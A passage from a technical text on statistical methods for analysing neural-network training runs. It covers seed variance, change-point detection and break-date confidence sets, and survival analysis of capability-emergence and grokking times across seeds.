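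Seed differences persist in larger models, at least in fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than any change to the data or recipe did. Runs can also agree on one metric and differ widely on another. All three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

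Small-model figures still help in estimating how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as significant. If both recipes have the same known seed standard deviation $\sigma$ and scores are normally distributed, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$. Madaan and colleagues found a $\sigma$ of 0.80 points on ARC Challenge, which gives a threshold of 2.2 points. Since $\sigma$ is unknown for the frontier model, it makes sense to check whether the conclusion would still hold if $\sigma$ were two or three times as large.

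A single run is also enough to prove that a recipe can produce a behaviour, but it is very weak evidence of how often the recipe does so. One success in one run gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the chance that the next run succeeds.

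## Testing for a change and dating it within one run

The sentence "the model formed induction heads abruptly at step 2,000" contains three claims: the metric moved, it moved abruptly, and it did so at step 2,000. A trajectory can support some of these without the others. To show that the metric moved, we have to rule out a level trajectory with ordinary fluctuations, and to show that it moved abruptly, we have to rule out a smooth rise. To date the move, we have to rule out other steps. If the change took many steps, we first have to define which one counts as its date.

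### Searching for a break at an unknown date

Take $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints of a metric whose mean may jump once, after checkpoint $m$. The usual statistic compares the averages on the two sides:

$$F(m)=\frac{(\bar Y_{\text{after}}-\bar Y_{\text{before}})^2}{\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}\right)}.$$

If the values are independent and we fix $m$ before seeing the data, $F(m)$ exceeds 3.84 (the square of 1.96) in 5% of stable series. But people usually choose $m$ by plotting the curve and finding where it seems to jump. This produces more false positives, because even a stable series has some point at which the two sides differ most. If we search the middle 70% of a long stable series, the largest $F(m)$ exceeds 3.84 about 43% of the time.

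Andrews (1993) worked out the distribution of this maximum. When the search leaves out 15% of the series at each end, the 5% critical value is about 8.7, so the two averages have to differ by almost three standard errors instead of two. Leaving out only 5% at each end raises the critical value to about 9.8, and the value grows without limit as the excluded share shrinks to zero.

This trimming can exclude the change a researcher is looking for. On Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, a 15% trim starts the search near step 21,000. Induction heads should form between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, so the test could never return the right date. To find it, a researcher would have to restrict the series to early training, where there are few checkpoints.

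Searching for the date also exaggerates the size of the change. In a stable series, the before-and-after difference is typically 0.7 standard errors at a date fixed in advance and about 1.8 at the date found by searching. The comparison is valid if the date comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier study or other seeds. Choosing the date on the odd checkpoints and testing it on the even ones doesn't work, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their fluctuations.

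Bai and Perron (1998) extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the set of dates that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit more than searching for one would by chance.

### False breaks from correlated checkpoints

The critical value of 8.7 is valid only if $\hat\sigma^2$ correctly measures how much an average varies. Serial dependence violates this condition and inflates every $F(m)$ by the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance. In a first-order autoregression with $\rho=0.5$, that ratio is 3, and the test finds a break in about 60% of long stable series. At $\rho=0.9$, the ratio is 19, and the test finds a break in practically all of them.

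We can put an estimate of the long-run variance in the denominator instead, but a real break inflates that estimate if we calculate the autocovariances around a single overall mean. A jump in the middle leaves a long stretch of values below that mean and a long stretch above it, which looks like extreme persistence. With 143 checkpoints and a Newey–West cutoff of 16 lags, the statistic for a mid-series jump can't exceed about 10 however large the jump is, so it can barely pass the critical value of 8.7. Removing the best-fitting jump before estimating the variance avoids this problem, but the estimate then tends to be too small in series that have no jump.

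A bootstrap can supply critical values that allow for the dependence. We fit an autoregression to the series assuming no change, simulate a few thousand series from it, and record the largest $F(m)$ in each. We then conclude that a change occurred if the observed maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. A true jump again pushes the estimated $\rho$ towards 1, which makes the test less likely to detect the jump. No method removes this difficulty entirely, because a short series with one jump looks much like a series with very slow fluctuations.

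### Smooth curves and the meaning of a date

Change-point software fits steps, so it describes any rising curve as a series of steps. If a metric climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 143 checkpoints, without noise, the best single step is at the midpoint and explains 75% of the variance, which makes $F(m)$ about 420. The test correctly rejects a constant mean, but the software would also report the midpoint as the break date with great confidence, even though the metric rises at the same rate there as everywhere else.

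Allowing several breaks doesn't solve this. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the total rise, repeated splitting cuts the line into about eight levels, unless the software imposes a lower limit. The number of "phases" then depends on the amount of noise and the number of checkpoints.

A gradual change is better dated by a feature of the curve, such as its onset, midpoint or steepest point. The onset is when the metric has completed a small, fixed share of its rise, such as 10%. The midpoint is when it has completed half, and the steepest point is when it rises fastest. Prior work on training curves has used both the steepest point and the first crossing of a threshold.

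These definitions can give very different dates. The table lists the dates that several of them give for one noiseless curve, $Y(t)=t^2/(t^2+5000^2)$, which rises from 0 towards 1. The dates for the fitted steps assume closely and evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Definition | Step |
|---|---|
| First knot of three joined lines on a logarithmic axis, with the outer two flat | 1,400 |
| Onset (10% of the rise) | 1,700 |
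| Steepest point on an ordinary axis | 2,900 |
| Steepest point on a logarithmic axis | 5,000 |
| Midpoint | 5,000 |
| Best single step, run ends at step 20,000 | 5,300 |
| Best single step, run ends at step 143,000 | 6,700 |

The steepest point moves when we change the axis. The fitted break moves by 1,400 steps when training continues, even though the early part of the curve stays the same. The onset and midpoint don't depend on the axis, but computing them requires knowing the starting level and final plateau.

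The standard error of the time at which the metric crosses a fixed level is roughly the noise divided by the slope. The curve above rises by 0.0001 per step at its midpoint, so noise of 0.05 makes the crossing time there uncertain by about 500 steps. The steepest point is usually harder to locate because it depends on differences between nearby checkpoints, which include noise from both.

Differences between checkpoints are, however, useful for testing whether a change was abrupt. If $\rho=0.9$ and the metric jumps by two standard deviations of its usual fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints, the jump is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of differences between neighbours. With 142 differences, the largest would exceed 3.6 standard deviations in at most about 5% of stable series, so this jump would usually stand out. If the same rise were spread evenly over ten checkpoints, each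 step would be only 0.45 standard deviations and none would stand out.

This test assumes the noise is equally strong throughout, so it is unreliable while the learning rate is changing. A positive result also means only that the change was fast relative to the checkpoint spacing. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a change that took 50 steps looks the same as one that took 800.

### Confidence sets for a break date

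If we accept that the mean jumped once, we can ask which dates are compatible with the data. Bai (1997) derived an interval around the least-squares date $\hat m$. For a jump of size $\delta$ and long-run variance $\Omega$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat m\pm\frac{11\,\Omega}{\delta^2}.$$

For a jump of two standard deviations, the interval for the date of the change extends about three checkpoints either way if the noise is independent, and 52 if $\rho=0.9$. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't shorten the interval in training steps, because the long-run variance $\Omega$ grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

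The interval is so long at $\rho=0.9$ because the least-squares method dates the jump by comparing levels, and a slow fluctuation next to the jump can shift the estimate a long way. If the jump happens between two consecutive checkpoints, the location of the largest difference between consecutive checkpoints is a much better estimate of its date.

Bai's interval has poor coverage when the break is small. The theory behind it assumes a break large enough for the estimate to land near the true date, so only the data around that date matter. In simulations with 100 observations, Casini and Perron (2019, *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models*) find that when the break is smaller, the estimated date is likely to fall near the true date, near the start or near the end. They attribute this to uncertainty about whether there was a break at all. The estimates are also lopsided,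 with early breaks tending to be dated too late and late ones too early.

A different approach is to test every possible date and keep those that the test doesn't reject. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Elliott and Müller (2007) base it on a simple idea: if the mean jumped after checkpoint $m$, then removing separate averages before and after $m$ should leave no sign of a further break. For a change in the mean, their statistic has the form

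$$U(m)=\frac{1}{m^2\,\hat\Omega}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat e_s\Big)^2+\frac{1}{(n-m)^2\,\hat\Omega}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{s=m+1}^{t}\hat e_s\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat e_s$ are the deviations from the two averages. If $m$ is wrong, part of the jump remains on one side and the running sums drift away from zero. If $m$ is right, the jump disappears completely, so coverage doesn't depend on its size. The method has the most accurate coverage of those that Casini and Perron discuss, but its sets can be very long, especially when the break is large.

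Casini and Perron's own method aims for good coverage with shorter sets:

1. Estimate the date and size of the break by least squares.
2. Use these estimates to simulate how the estimated date would vary, given the length of the series and the position of the break.
3. Keep the most probable dates until their probabilities add up to 95%.

Because the simulated distribution can have several peaks, the result may be a set with gaps instead of one interval. In one example, the slope of a regression changed by 0.3 at observation 35 of 100. Least squares estimated the break at observation 70, and the 95% set was {1–12} and {18–100}. The set excluded only five dates, so the data barely narrow down when the break happened. Bai's interval was 55 observations long and missed the true date. The Elliott–Müller set also contained 95 observations and included the true date.

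With a change of 0.8 at the same place, the estimate was 25 and the set was {12–38}, which contains the true date. Bai's interval was shorter but missed it again. With a change of 1.5, the estimate was 36 and all three methods covered the true date. Each example is a single simulated series, so it doesn't measure coverage. In Casini and Perron's wider simulations, their sets had adequate coverage for every break size and location they tried, and were shorter than Elliott and Müller's.

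The least-squares criterion is often nearly flat across dates, so the date that minimizes it is unstable. In a companion paper, *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2019), Casini and Perron combine the criterion with the simulated distribution of the least-squares date and average over the result instead of taking the single best date. This gave smaller errors in their simulations.

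Both papers assume that past errors don't help predict the next one, but training curves violate this assumption. The variance formulas in the simulation step use squared residuals and no autocovariances. At $\rho=0.9$ they would make the break look much clearer than it is, and the sets would be too short.

### Changes that begin slowly

Economists who study price bubbles face a problem that resembles dating the onset of a capability. In the standard model, a price follows a random walk, then starts to grow exponentially, and later collapses. At first the growth is so slow that the price still looks like a random walk.

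Kurozumi and Skrobotov (2026), in *Confidence Sets for the Emergence, Collapse, and Recovery Dates of a Bubble*, simulated such series with 200 observations and built nominal 90% confidence sets by inverting several tests. When the bubble grew by 1% per period, a set based on likelihood ratios contained the true emergence date only 19% of the time. Only one of the four methods had coverage close to 90%, and its set included on average 61% of the dates up to the collapse. The sets were shorter when the bubble grew faster.

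These results assume that the researcher knows when the collapse happened. When the collapse date was also estimated, every method fell short of 90% for small bubbles. In 16% of simulations, the estimated collapse came before the true emergence, so the period searched did not contain the emergence. At 3% growth, this happened in 2% of simulations. The same risk arises when a researcher cuts a training curve where its plateau seems to begin and then dates the onset within what remains.

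Kurozumi and Skrobotov also applied the method to the Nikkei 225 index of Japanese shares from September 2012 to August 2013. The estimated emergence date was 14 November 2012, well before the Bank of Japan announced an inflation target in January 2013. But the 90% set included the day after the announcement, so the data don't rule out the announcement as the trigger of the rise. The set excluded early April, when the bank began its large-scale monetary easing.

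The set contained 61 trading days, or 37% of the possible dates. An interval based on the large-sample distribution of the estimate would have covered 81%. For the sudden collapse, the set contained only ten days.

### Intervals based on shuffling

Some recent methods avoid assumptions about the shape of the noise. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests*, start from any estimate of the change point and test windows of decreasing size around it. If a window doesn't contain the change, its values should be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The test shuffles the values many times and checks whether the original order shows a larger difference between the two sides of the estimate than most shuffled orders do. If it does, the test rejects exchangeability and the method moves to a smaller window. When the test first fails to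 reject, the method returns the previous, larger window.

If the data on each side of a single change are independent, the interval contains the true date of the change at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever the sample size. In simulations with 500 observations and a 90% target, coverage was at least 90% at every strength of change tested. An earlier method by the same researchers, which tests each date separately by shuffling the values on either side of it, gave narrower intervals in the same setting but took much longer to compute.

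Neither guarantee holds under serial dependence, because shuffling destroys the slow fluctuations in the original order. A stable window can then appear to contain a change, and the interval can be too narrow to include the true date. The method estimates the dividing point from every second value and runs the test on the others. With $\rho=0.9$, neighbours in the test half have a correlation of 0.81. In a long stable window with a dividing point fixed in advance, a test at the 10% level would then reject about 34% of the time. The actual rate would probably be higher, because the dividing point is estimated from the checkpoints in between, which share the same fluctuations.

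Thinning the series until its values are nearly independent leaves too little data. To bring a correlation of 0.9 down to 0.1, we would have to keep only every 22nd checkpoint, which leaves seven of Pythia's 143. The test would use three of those. Three values have only six orderings, so the p-value couldn't fall below 1/6, and a 90% interval would always include every date. Hore and Ramdas list more general dependence as future work.

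### Knots on induction-head curves

Studies of training curves mostly use simpler methods. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three joined straight lines to each prefix-matching curve, one each for the initial flat phase, the steep rise and the plateau. They took the first knot, where the flat phase meets the rise, as the emergence point.

Such a fit returns a knot for any curve, so the researchers first checked whether a head had formed at all. A model that can see only four tokens gives each of them a lot of attention by chance. They simulated random attention and found that, to be above chance at the 1% level, the score had to reach 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with sixteen. The models with these context sizes didn't reach their thresholds, so the researchers left them out of the dating.

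They described the 95% intervals for the six configurations with three seeds as tight. Their figures allow a rough check with Student's $t$, working with the logarithm of the number of updates because the published values fit that scale:

| Batch size, context length | Mean emergence, updates | 95% $t$ interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 20,300 | 14,400 to 28,600 |
| 16, 2,048 | 2,870 | 2,740 to 3,010 |

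The upper end of one interval is almost twice its lower end, while the other interval is less than 10% wide. With three seeds, the standard deviations are very uncertain, so the narrow interval may be partly due to luck.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely a change can be dated. With a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024, the average knot came at about 127 million tokens, with a standard deviation across seeds of only about 7 million. But the nearest checkpoints were at 100 and 200 million tokens. A fitted line can place a knot between checkpoints only by assuming that the metric follows straight lines there. All three seeds had the same checkpoint grid, so if that assumption is wrong, all three knots could be off in the same direction and still agree closely.

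We could get an interval for the knot in a single run by resampling the residuals around the three lines, in blocks or with a fitted autoregression, and refitting the lines. The interval would account for fluctuation within the run but not for an error in the assumed shape.

The date also depends on the metric. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at completing a repeated pattern rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. This makes sense because accuracy doesn't improve until the correct token becomes the model's top choice, so a token can climb from 50,000th place to second without changing it. The metric also affected their estimate of how batch size changes the timing. According to their fitted equations, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before emergence by 23% when emergence is dated by the prefix-matching score and by 34% when it is dated by accuracy.

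### Hidden Markov models of training

Other researchers used a statistical model to divide training into phases. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 summaries of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these summaries, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own average summary values and probabilities of moving to other states. Van der Wal and colleagues used this approach to identify the five states in their Pythia runs.

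For each of their main tasks, Hu and colleagues trained 40 seeds. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. On modular addition, where a small network learns to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, the seeds took different routes. Some went directly from the initial state to the final one and generalized early. Others passed through one or two further states and took thousands of epochs longer. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

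That is useful evidence of differences between seeds, but the state boundaries are weak evidence of abrupt change. Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and described its learning as smooth and hardly affected by the seed. The state model still divided training into a chain of states, which all 40 runs passed through in the same order. The summaries changed in similar ways at each transition, with the weights steadily growing. We would expect this pattern from fitting constant levels to a gradual curve.

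Serial dependence is also a problem for a hidden Markov model of this kind, which treats checkpoints in the same state as independent draws around that state's average. A slow fluctuation violates this assumption and can look like a visit to another state. The information criterion counts each correlated checkpoint as new evidence, so it tends to favour too many states. The model's probabilities for each state at each checkpoint rest on the same assumption and change too sharply from one state to the next, so they don't provide a reliable interval for the date of a transition.

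To test whether a boundary is abrupt, one could fit a smooth curve with correlated noise to the same summaries, generate artificial runs from it, and fit the hidden Markov model to those. If the artificial runs also split into states, the boundaries in the real runs don't show that anything happened suddenly.

### A test with a known answer

It is hard to say how well these methods work because usually nobody knows when a network really changed. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, created a case where this could be known by training image encoders without labels on synthetic pictures generated from three known quantities. At each checkpoint, Kakati used linear regression to try to recover those quantities from the encoder's features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the regression's accuracy rose and then fell abruptly.

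Kakati dated the onset of a decline to the first checkpoint after the peak at which accuracy had fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop. To test whether someone without access to the three quantities could have noticed the decline, Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, including the training loss and measures of how evenly the features spread across directions. Kakati applied three standard alarm methods to these signals, each of which accumulates or averages recent deviations and raises an alarm when the result crosses a threshold. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset.

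The best combinations of signal and alarm method gave timely alarms for 9 of 26 declines. One of these combinations also raised false alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and others did so in 5 to 7. Alarms based on the training loss were timely for at most 4 declines.

Even nine is optimistic, because Kakati picked the best combinations afterwards from more than 150, which is the same problem as picking the best date. If each combination were timely 15% of the time by luck, independently of the others, the best of 162 would have about an 80% chance of reaching nine or more. The real probability is lower because many of the combinations are variants of each other, but a new study would probably find fewer than nine.

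The thresholds were also uncertain. Kakati set each one 10% above the largest value that the alarm statistic reached in four control runs. A new run from the same distribution as the controls would exceed the largest of four values 20% of the time. The 10% margin lowers that rate, but four runs are too few to measure by how much. The controls also came from a different distribution of pictures.

The main obstacle was the signals rather than the alarm methods. Kakati first computed one signal, LiDAR, on the wrong groups of pictures, which shared one of the three quantities and varied in the other two. With this version and one way of setting thresholds, two of the alarm methods caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines on time, with at most one false alarm. Building such groups requires knowing the quantities, so this version can't serve as a monitor in ordinary training. With the groups LiDAR normally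 uses, the same methods caught at most one decline. Most of the other signals kept improving while the encoder got worse, and a better test for breaks can't find a change that doesn't show up in the metric.

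## Emergence times across seeds

Supporting a claim about when a training recipe produces a change requires emergence times from several runs. These times are hard to analyze because checkpoints locate each one only roughly and some runs never meet the criterion. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients outlive a study, and the methods they use, called survival analysis, also work for training runs.

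### Censored times

In the fictitious experiment, run 1 failed the criterion at step 3,000 and met it at step 4,000. Its emergence time lies in that gap, so it is interval-censored. Run 5 had not met the criterion by step 20,000, so its time is right-censored. It is later than 20,000 and may be infinite. If the team had saved its first checkpoint at step 5,000, runs 1, 2 and 3 would already have met the criterion. Their times would be left-censored, and we would know only that they were no later than 5,000.

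A study can report the gap between the last check that failed the criterion and the first that met it. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) does this when it compares predicted with observed learning times, and also reports how often the prediction was off by no more than that gap.

A noisy metric can cross the emergence threshold by chance, and saving more checkpoints makes this more likely. If a metric stays around two standard deviations below the threshold, each check has a 2.3% chance of a false crossing, and 20 independent checks have a 37% chance of at least one. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold reduces this to about 1%, although the reduction is smaller when the noise is correlated across checkpoints.

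A single late outlier can distort a threshold that depends on the run's own later values. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) first set the threshold at half of each run's maximum, then switched to fixed thresholds after such an outlier broke this rule.

### Survival curves

The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that a run has not yet met the criterion at step $t$. The usual estimate is that of Kaplan and Meier. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, uses it because waiting for every program to finish would have taken too long. The formula is

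$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{i:\,t_i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of runs that meet the criterion at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still being observed without having met it just before. If we date each event at the checkpoint that revealed it, the five runs give:

1. At step 4,000, one of five runs meets the criterion, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 0.8.
2. At step 5,000, two of the remaining four do, and the curve falls by half to 0.4.
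3. At step 7,000, one of the remaining two does, which leaves 0.2.
4. Nothing happens after that, so the curve stays at 0.2 until step 20,000, where the data end.

Counting would have given the same numbers here, but the formula becomes useful when runs stop at different steps. Suppose run 2 had crashed just after step 4,000. The final value would then be $0.8\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=0.27$. Treating the crashed run as a failure would give 0.4, and leaving it out would give 0.25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the fact that run 2 had not met the criterion by step 4,000, and assumes it would have continued like the other runs that had not yet met it. That assumption fails if the crash was related to the outcome, or if someone stopped the run because it looked unlikely to meet the criterion.

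Turnbull (1976) extended the method to interval-censored times. When every run has the same checkpoints, Turnbull's estimate matches the Kaplan–Meier curve at each one. It assigns probability 0.2 to the gap between 3,000 and 4,000, 0.4 to the next gap, 0.2 to the gap between 6,000 and 7,000, and 0.2 to times after 20,000. It doesn't determine where in a gap the probability lies.

If some checkpoints are missing, the gaps can overlap. Suppose the team lost run 4's checkpoints at steps 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000, so that its time could be anywhere between 3,000 and 7,000. Turnbull's method then works like this:

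1. Find the shortest gaps that the data can distinguish. Here they are 3,000 to 4,000, which contains run 1, and 4,000 to 5,000, which contains runs 2 and 3. Run 5 stays beyond 20,000.
2. Start by dividing run 4 equally between the first two gaps. Their probabilities are then 1.5/5 and 2.5/5, or 0.3 and 0.5.
3. Divide run 4 again in proportion to these probabilities, which gives 0.275 and 0.525.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing, at 0.267 and 0.533.

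### Means and medians when a run never finishes

If we date each event at the midpoint of its gap, the four successful runs have times of 3,500, 4,500, 4,500 and 6,500 steps, with an average of 4,750. This average describes only runs that succeed within 20,000 steps, so it would be the same if another twenty runs had failed.

The restricted mean time includes every run by capping the time $T$ at a horizon $\tau$:

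$$\mathrm{E}[\min(T,\tau)]=\int_0^\tau S(t)\,dt.$$

With a horizon of 20,000 steps, run 5 counts as 20,000, and the estimate is $39{,}000/5=7{,}800$ steps. This is how many of the first 20,000 steps a run spends without an induction head, on average. Dating every event at the start or the end of its gap would change the estimate only to 7,400 or 8,200.

The differences between seeds matter much more. A $t$ interval for the restricted mean extends from −800 to 16,400. Emergence times cannot be negative, so the lower end shows that a normal distribution fits them badly.

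The restricted mean also depends on the horizon, so two recipes' restricted means can be compared only at the same horizon. If run 5 still had no induction head at step 143,000, the restricted mean to that step would be 32,400. If none of a recipe's runs succeed, its restricted mean equals the horizon and the standard deviation is zero, although we have learned nothing about how much longer the runs would need. Li also reports restricted means for the time an optimizer takes to leave a region around its starting weights.

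Some studies of grokking report restricted means. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs poorly on held-out ones until much later. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) trained networks for 50,000 epochs without early stopping. It reports the number of successful runs, their average time, and the restricted mean for all runs. To compare two setups, it takes the difference in capped times between paired runs with the same seeds. The restricted means in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) also include reinforcement-learning agents that never reach the target score.

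The median doesn't require a horizon if more than half of the runs succeed. The median of our five times lies between 4,000 and 5,000, whether or not run 5 eventually succeeds. As with the median rise, the range from the smallest to the largest time covers the recipe's median with probability 93.75%. The range starts between 3,000 and 4,000 and has no finite upper end, because the largest time belongs to run 5. An unbounded range is reasonable, since one failure in five runs doesn't rule out that most runs of the recipe fail. With ten runs, the range from the second-smallest to the second-largest time covers the median with probability 97.9%, and its upper end is finite even if one run fails.

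### Ten Pythia runs per size

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated when several capabilities emerged in the 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes. One capability was completing a repeated string, which they tested with a single prompt. They counted it as having emerged if the correct token was the model's top prediction at the final checkpoint. They then dated emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint with a correct prediction and the checkpoint before it.

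All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned at different points throughout training, and larger models learned earlier on average. An average of observed times excludes the runs that never learned, which makes small models seem to learn earlier than they do. Including those runs would strengthen the finding that larger models learn earlier.

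Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first success. This method checks a checkpoint in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. It takes about eight evaluations per run instead of 154, but it assumes that a model never loses the capability after learning it. Suppose a model learned the task at step 2,000, lost it at 60,000 and relearned it at 100,000. The model would fail the first check, near the middle of training, so the search would move to the second half and return step 100,000. If the model never relearned the task, it would be counted as never having learned it.

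Baherwani and colleagues report that the assumption held in their data, but it can fail for other metrics. Howe found that the induction-head score of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes networks whose test accuracy fell again after grokking, at a step that varied with the seed. When reversals are possible, it is safer to evaluate every checkpoint and report the first success and any later loss separately.

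Emergence times also varied between prompts for the same task. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts, they included only the runs that had learned all of them, which left seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. The result that all ten runs learned the task is therefore specific to one prompt.

In a smaller experiment, they trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, and none learned to copy. They suspect the different training data was responsible. Censoring could also explain this, because 5,000 steps is only 3.5% of Pythia's full training.

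### What the spacing of checkpoints hides

Howe examined five Pythia suites, which cover three model sizes and include versions trained on deduplicated data. In all five, induction heads appeared between the checkpoints at 1.07 billion and about 2.1 billion tokens, earlier than in Olsson and colleagues' models. The five suites share the same batch size and context length, and Howe considers their agreement consistent with the idea that these two settings determine the timing.

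But these two checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, and Pythia has none in between. The data would look the same if one suite had formed its induction heads at step 520 and another at step 990, so the agreement shows only that the times were within a factor of two of each other.

Howe also trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed and evaluated them much more often. Their emergence times ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps, a factor of 1.31. If the checkpoints had been as far apart in relative terms as steps 512 and 1,000, with the grid placed at random on a logarithmic axis, all 30 times would have fallen between the same two checkpoints about 60% of the time, giving a standard deviation across seeds of zero. The ten-seed Pythia release has the same early checkpoints, so variation of this size can't be detected with its additional seeds either.

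When emergence times are spread over many gaps between checkpoints, dating each one at the midpoint of its gap does little harm. The rounding errors are nearly independent, so they tend to average out across seeds. Their standard deviation is the gap divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 290 steps for gaps of 1,000. When all the runs fall into one gap, they get the same date, and the rounding errors no longer average out. Adding seeds then reduces the standard error but not the error in the date. If the team saved the optimizer's state and the data order, it can restart each run from the last checkpoint before the change and save more often.

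### How widely grokking times vary

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations with one seed each, then repeated ten of the configurations with five seeds to measure the effect of the seed. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8%. The reported maximum was 18%, in a configuration where grokking was barely possible.

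The table in the paper doesn't fit that maximum. In one configuration, the four of five runs that grokked took 350 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 238 and a coefficient of variation of 68%. Even this figure excludes the most extreme run, which did not grok. If that run continued to the limit of 150,000 steps, the restricted mean would be 30,280 steps.

Another configuration has a standard deviation of zero because all five runs were recorded as grokking at step 300. The published figures are consistent with times recorded only every 100 steps, so the actual times may differ by up to 100 steps, a third of the recorded mean.

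Emergence times varied more in other experiments. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with five seeds. The runs grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500, a coefficient of variation of 49%. The slowest run used the last of the five seeds, and without it the coefficient would have been 12%. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), by the same group, estimated the variation between runs of one configuration at about 20%.

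These figures come from different networks, so they needn't agree. They are also imprecise. With five runs and normally distributed emergence times, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. An observed coefficient of variation of 8% in one configuration is therefore compatible with a true value from about 5% to 23%.

Some studies select their runs by outcome. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 1,000 runs on its first task. Of these, 177 reached a final test accuracy of 95%, 105 met all of the study's criteria, and the main analysis used the first 30 of those. This selection is sensible for studying the mechanism, but the spread of grokking times among the 30 describes only runs that pass the screening.

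### Averages that leave out the slow runs

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied how model size affects the time a network takes to memorize random labels and the time it takes to generalize on modular division. They used ten seeds for each combination of model size and dataset and trained each for at most 5,000 epochs. For each combination, they averaged the times of only the seeds that reached the threshold within that limit.

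Averages over finished runs are too low whenever some seeds are still unfinished. Suppose learning times for a small model are evenly distributed between 3,000 and 9,000 epochs, with a mean of 6,000. If training stops at epoch 5,000, only a third of the runs finish, and their mean is 4,000. Making the model slower would hardly change this average, because it excludes every run that needs more than 5,000 epochs. A curve of learning time against model size therefore flattens near the limit even if the true times keep rising.

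In one fit of memorization time, Song and Ye kept 3,324 runs and dropped 1,076. The runs covered 440 combinations of size and dataset, with ten seeds each. In 105 of these combinations no seed finished, which accounts for 1,050 of the dropped runs. Only 26 dropped runs came from the other 335 combinations, so most of their averages include all ten seeds. The larger problem is that the fit leaves out the slowest combinations.

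The problem is more serious for the memorization law that they used to predict where grokking disappears. That fit covered a narrower range and excluded 966 of 1,640 runs. It used 70 averages. Three came from combinations in which only four of the 30 runs reached the threshold, so each of those averages includes only the fastest one or two of ten seeds. The fit still gave them the same weight as averages of all ten. To get a confidence interval for the prediction, they resampled datasets but kept these averages fixed, and they note that the interval doesn't include uncertainty from unobserved times.

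Leaving out failures can also make an effect look smaller. Truong and colleagues tested an intervention meant to delay grokking, in runs limited to 50,000 steps. All ten ordinary runs grokked, after 14,360 steps on average. With the intervention and an added control on weight size, 28 of 30 runs grokked, and the reported average was 22,664 steps, 8,304 later than the ordinary runs. If that average covers only the 28 successful runs, counting the other two as 50,000 raises the delay to about 10,100 steps.

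A regression for censored times can include runs that don't finish within the limit. It uses the probability of the observed time for a run that finishes, and the probability of lasting beyond the limit for one that doesn't. Kataria fitted the main power law to the 297 runs that grokked, then checked it with a censored regression that also included 59 unfinished runs. The effects of width, data, learning rate and weight decay had the same signs in both fits. Both excluded another 28 runs that diverged at high learning rates and low weight decay. Grokking was also less common at low weight decay, so divergence may be related to the outcome.

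### How many seeds show the change

Often the claim is only that a change happens reliably, not when it happens. If $k$ of $n$ independent runs show the change by a fixed horizon, the binomial distribution gives exact 95% bounds on the true share of the recipe's runs that would show it by then. The lower bound is the share at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper bound is the share at which $k$ or fewer would. When every run succeeds, the lower bound solves $p^n=0.025$, which gives $p=0.025^{1/n}$.

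| Runs that show the change | Exact 95% interval for the recipe's share |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 28 of 30 | 78% to 99% |
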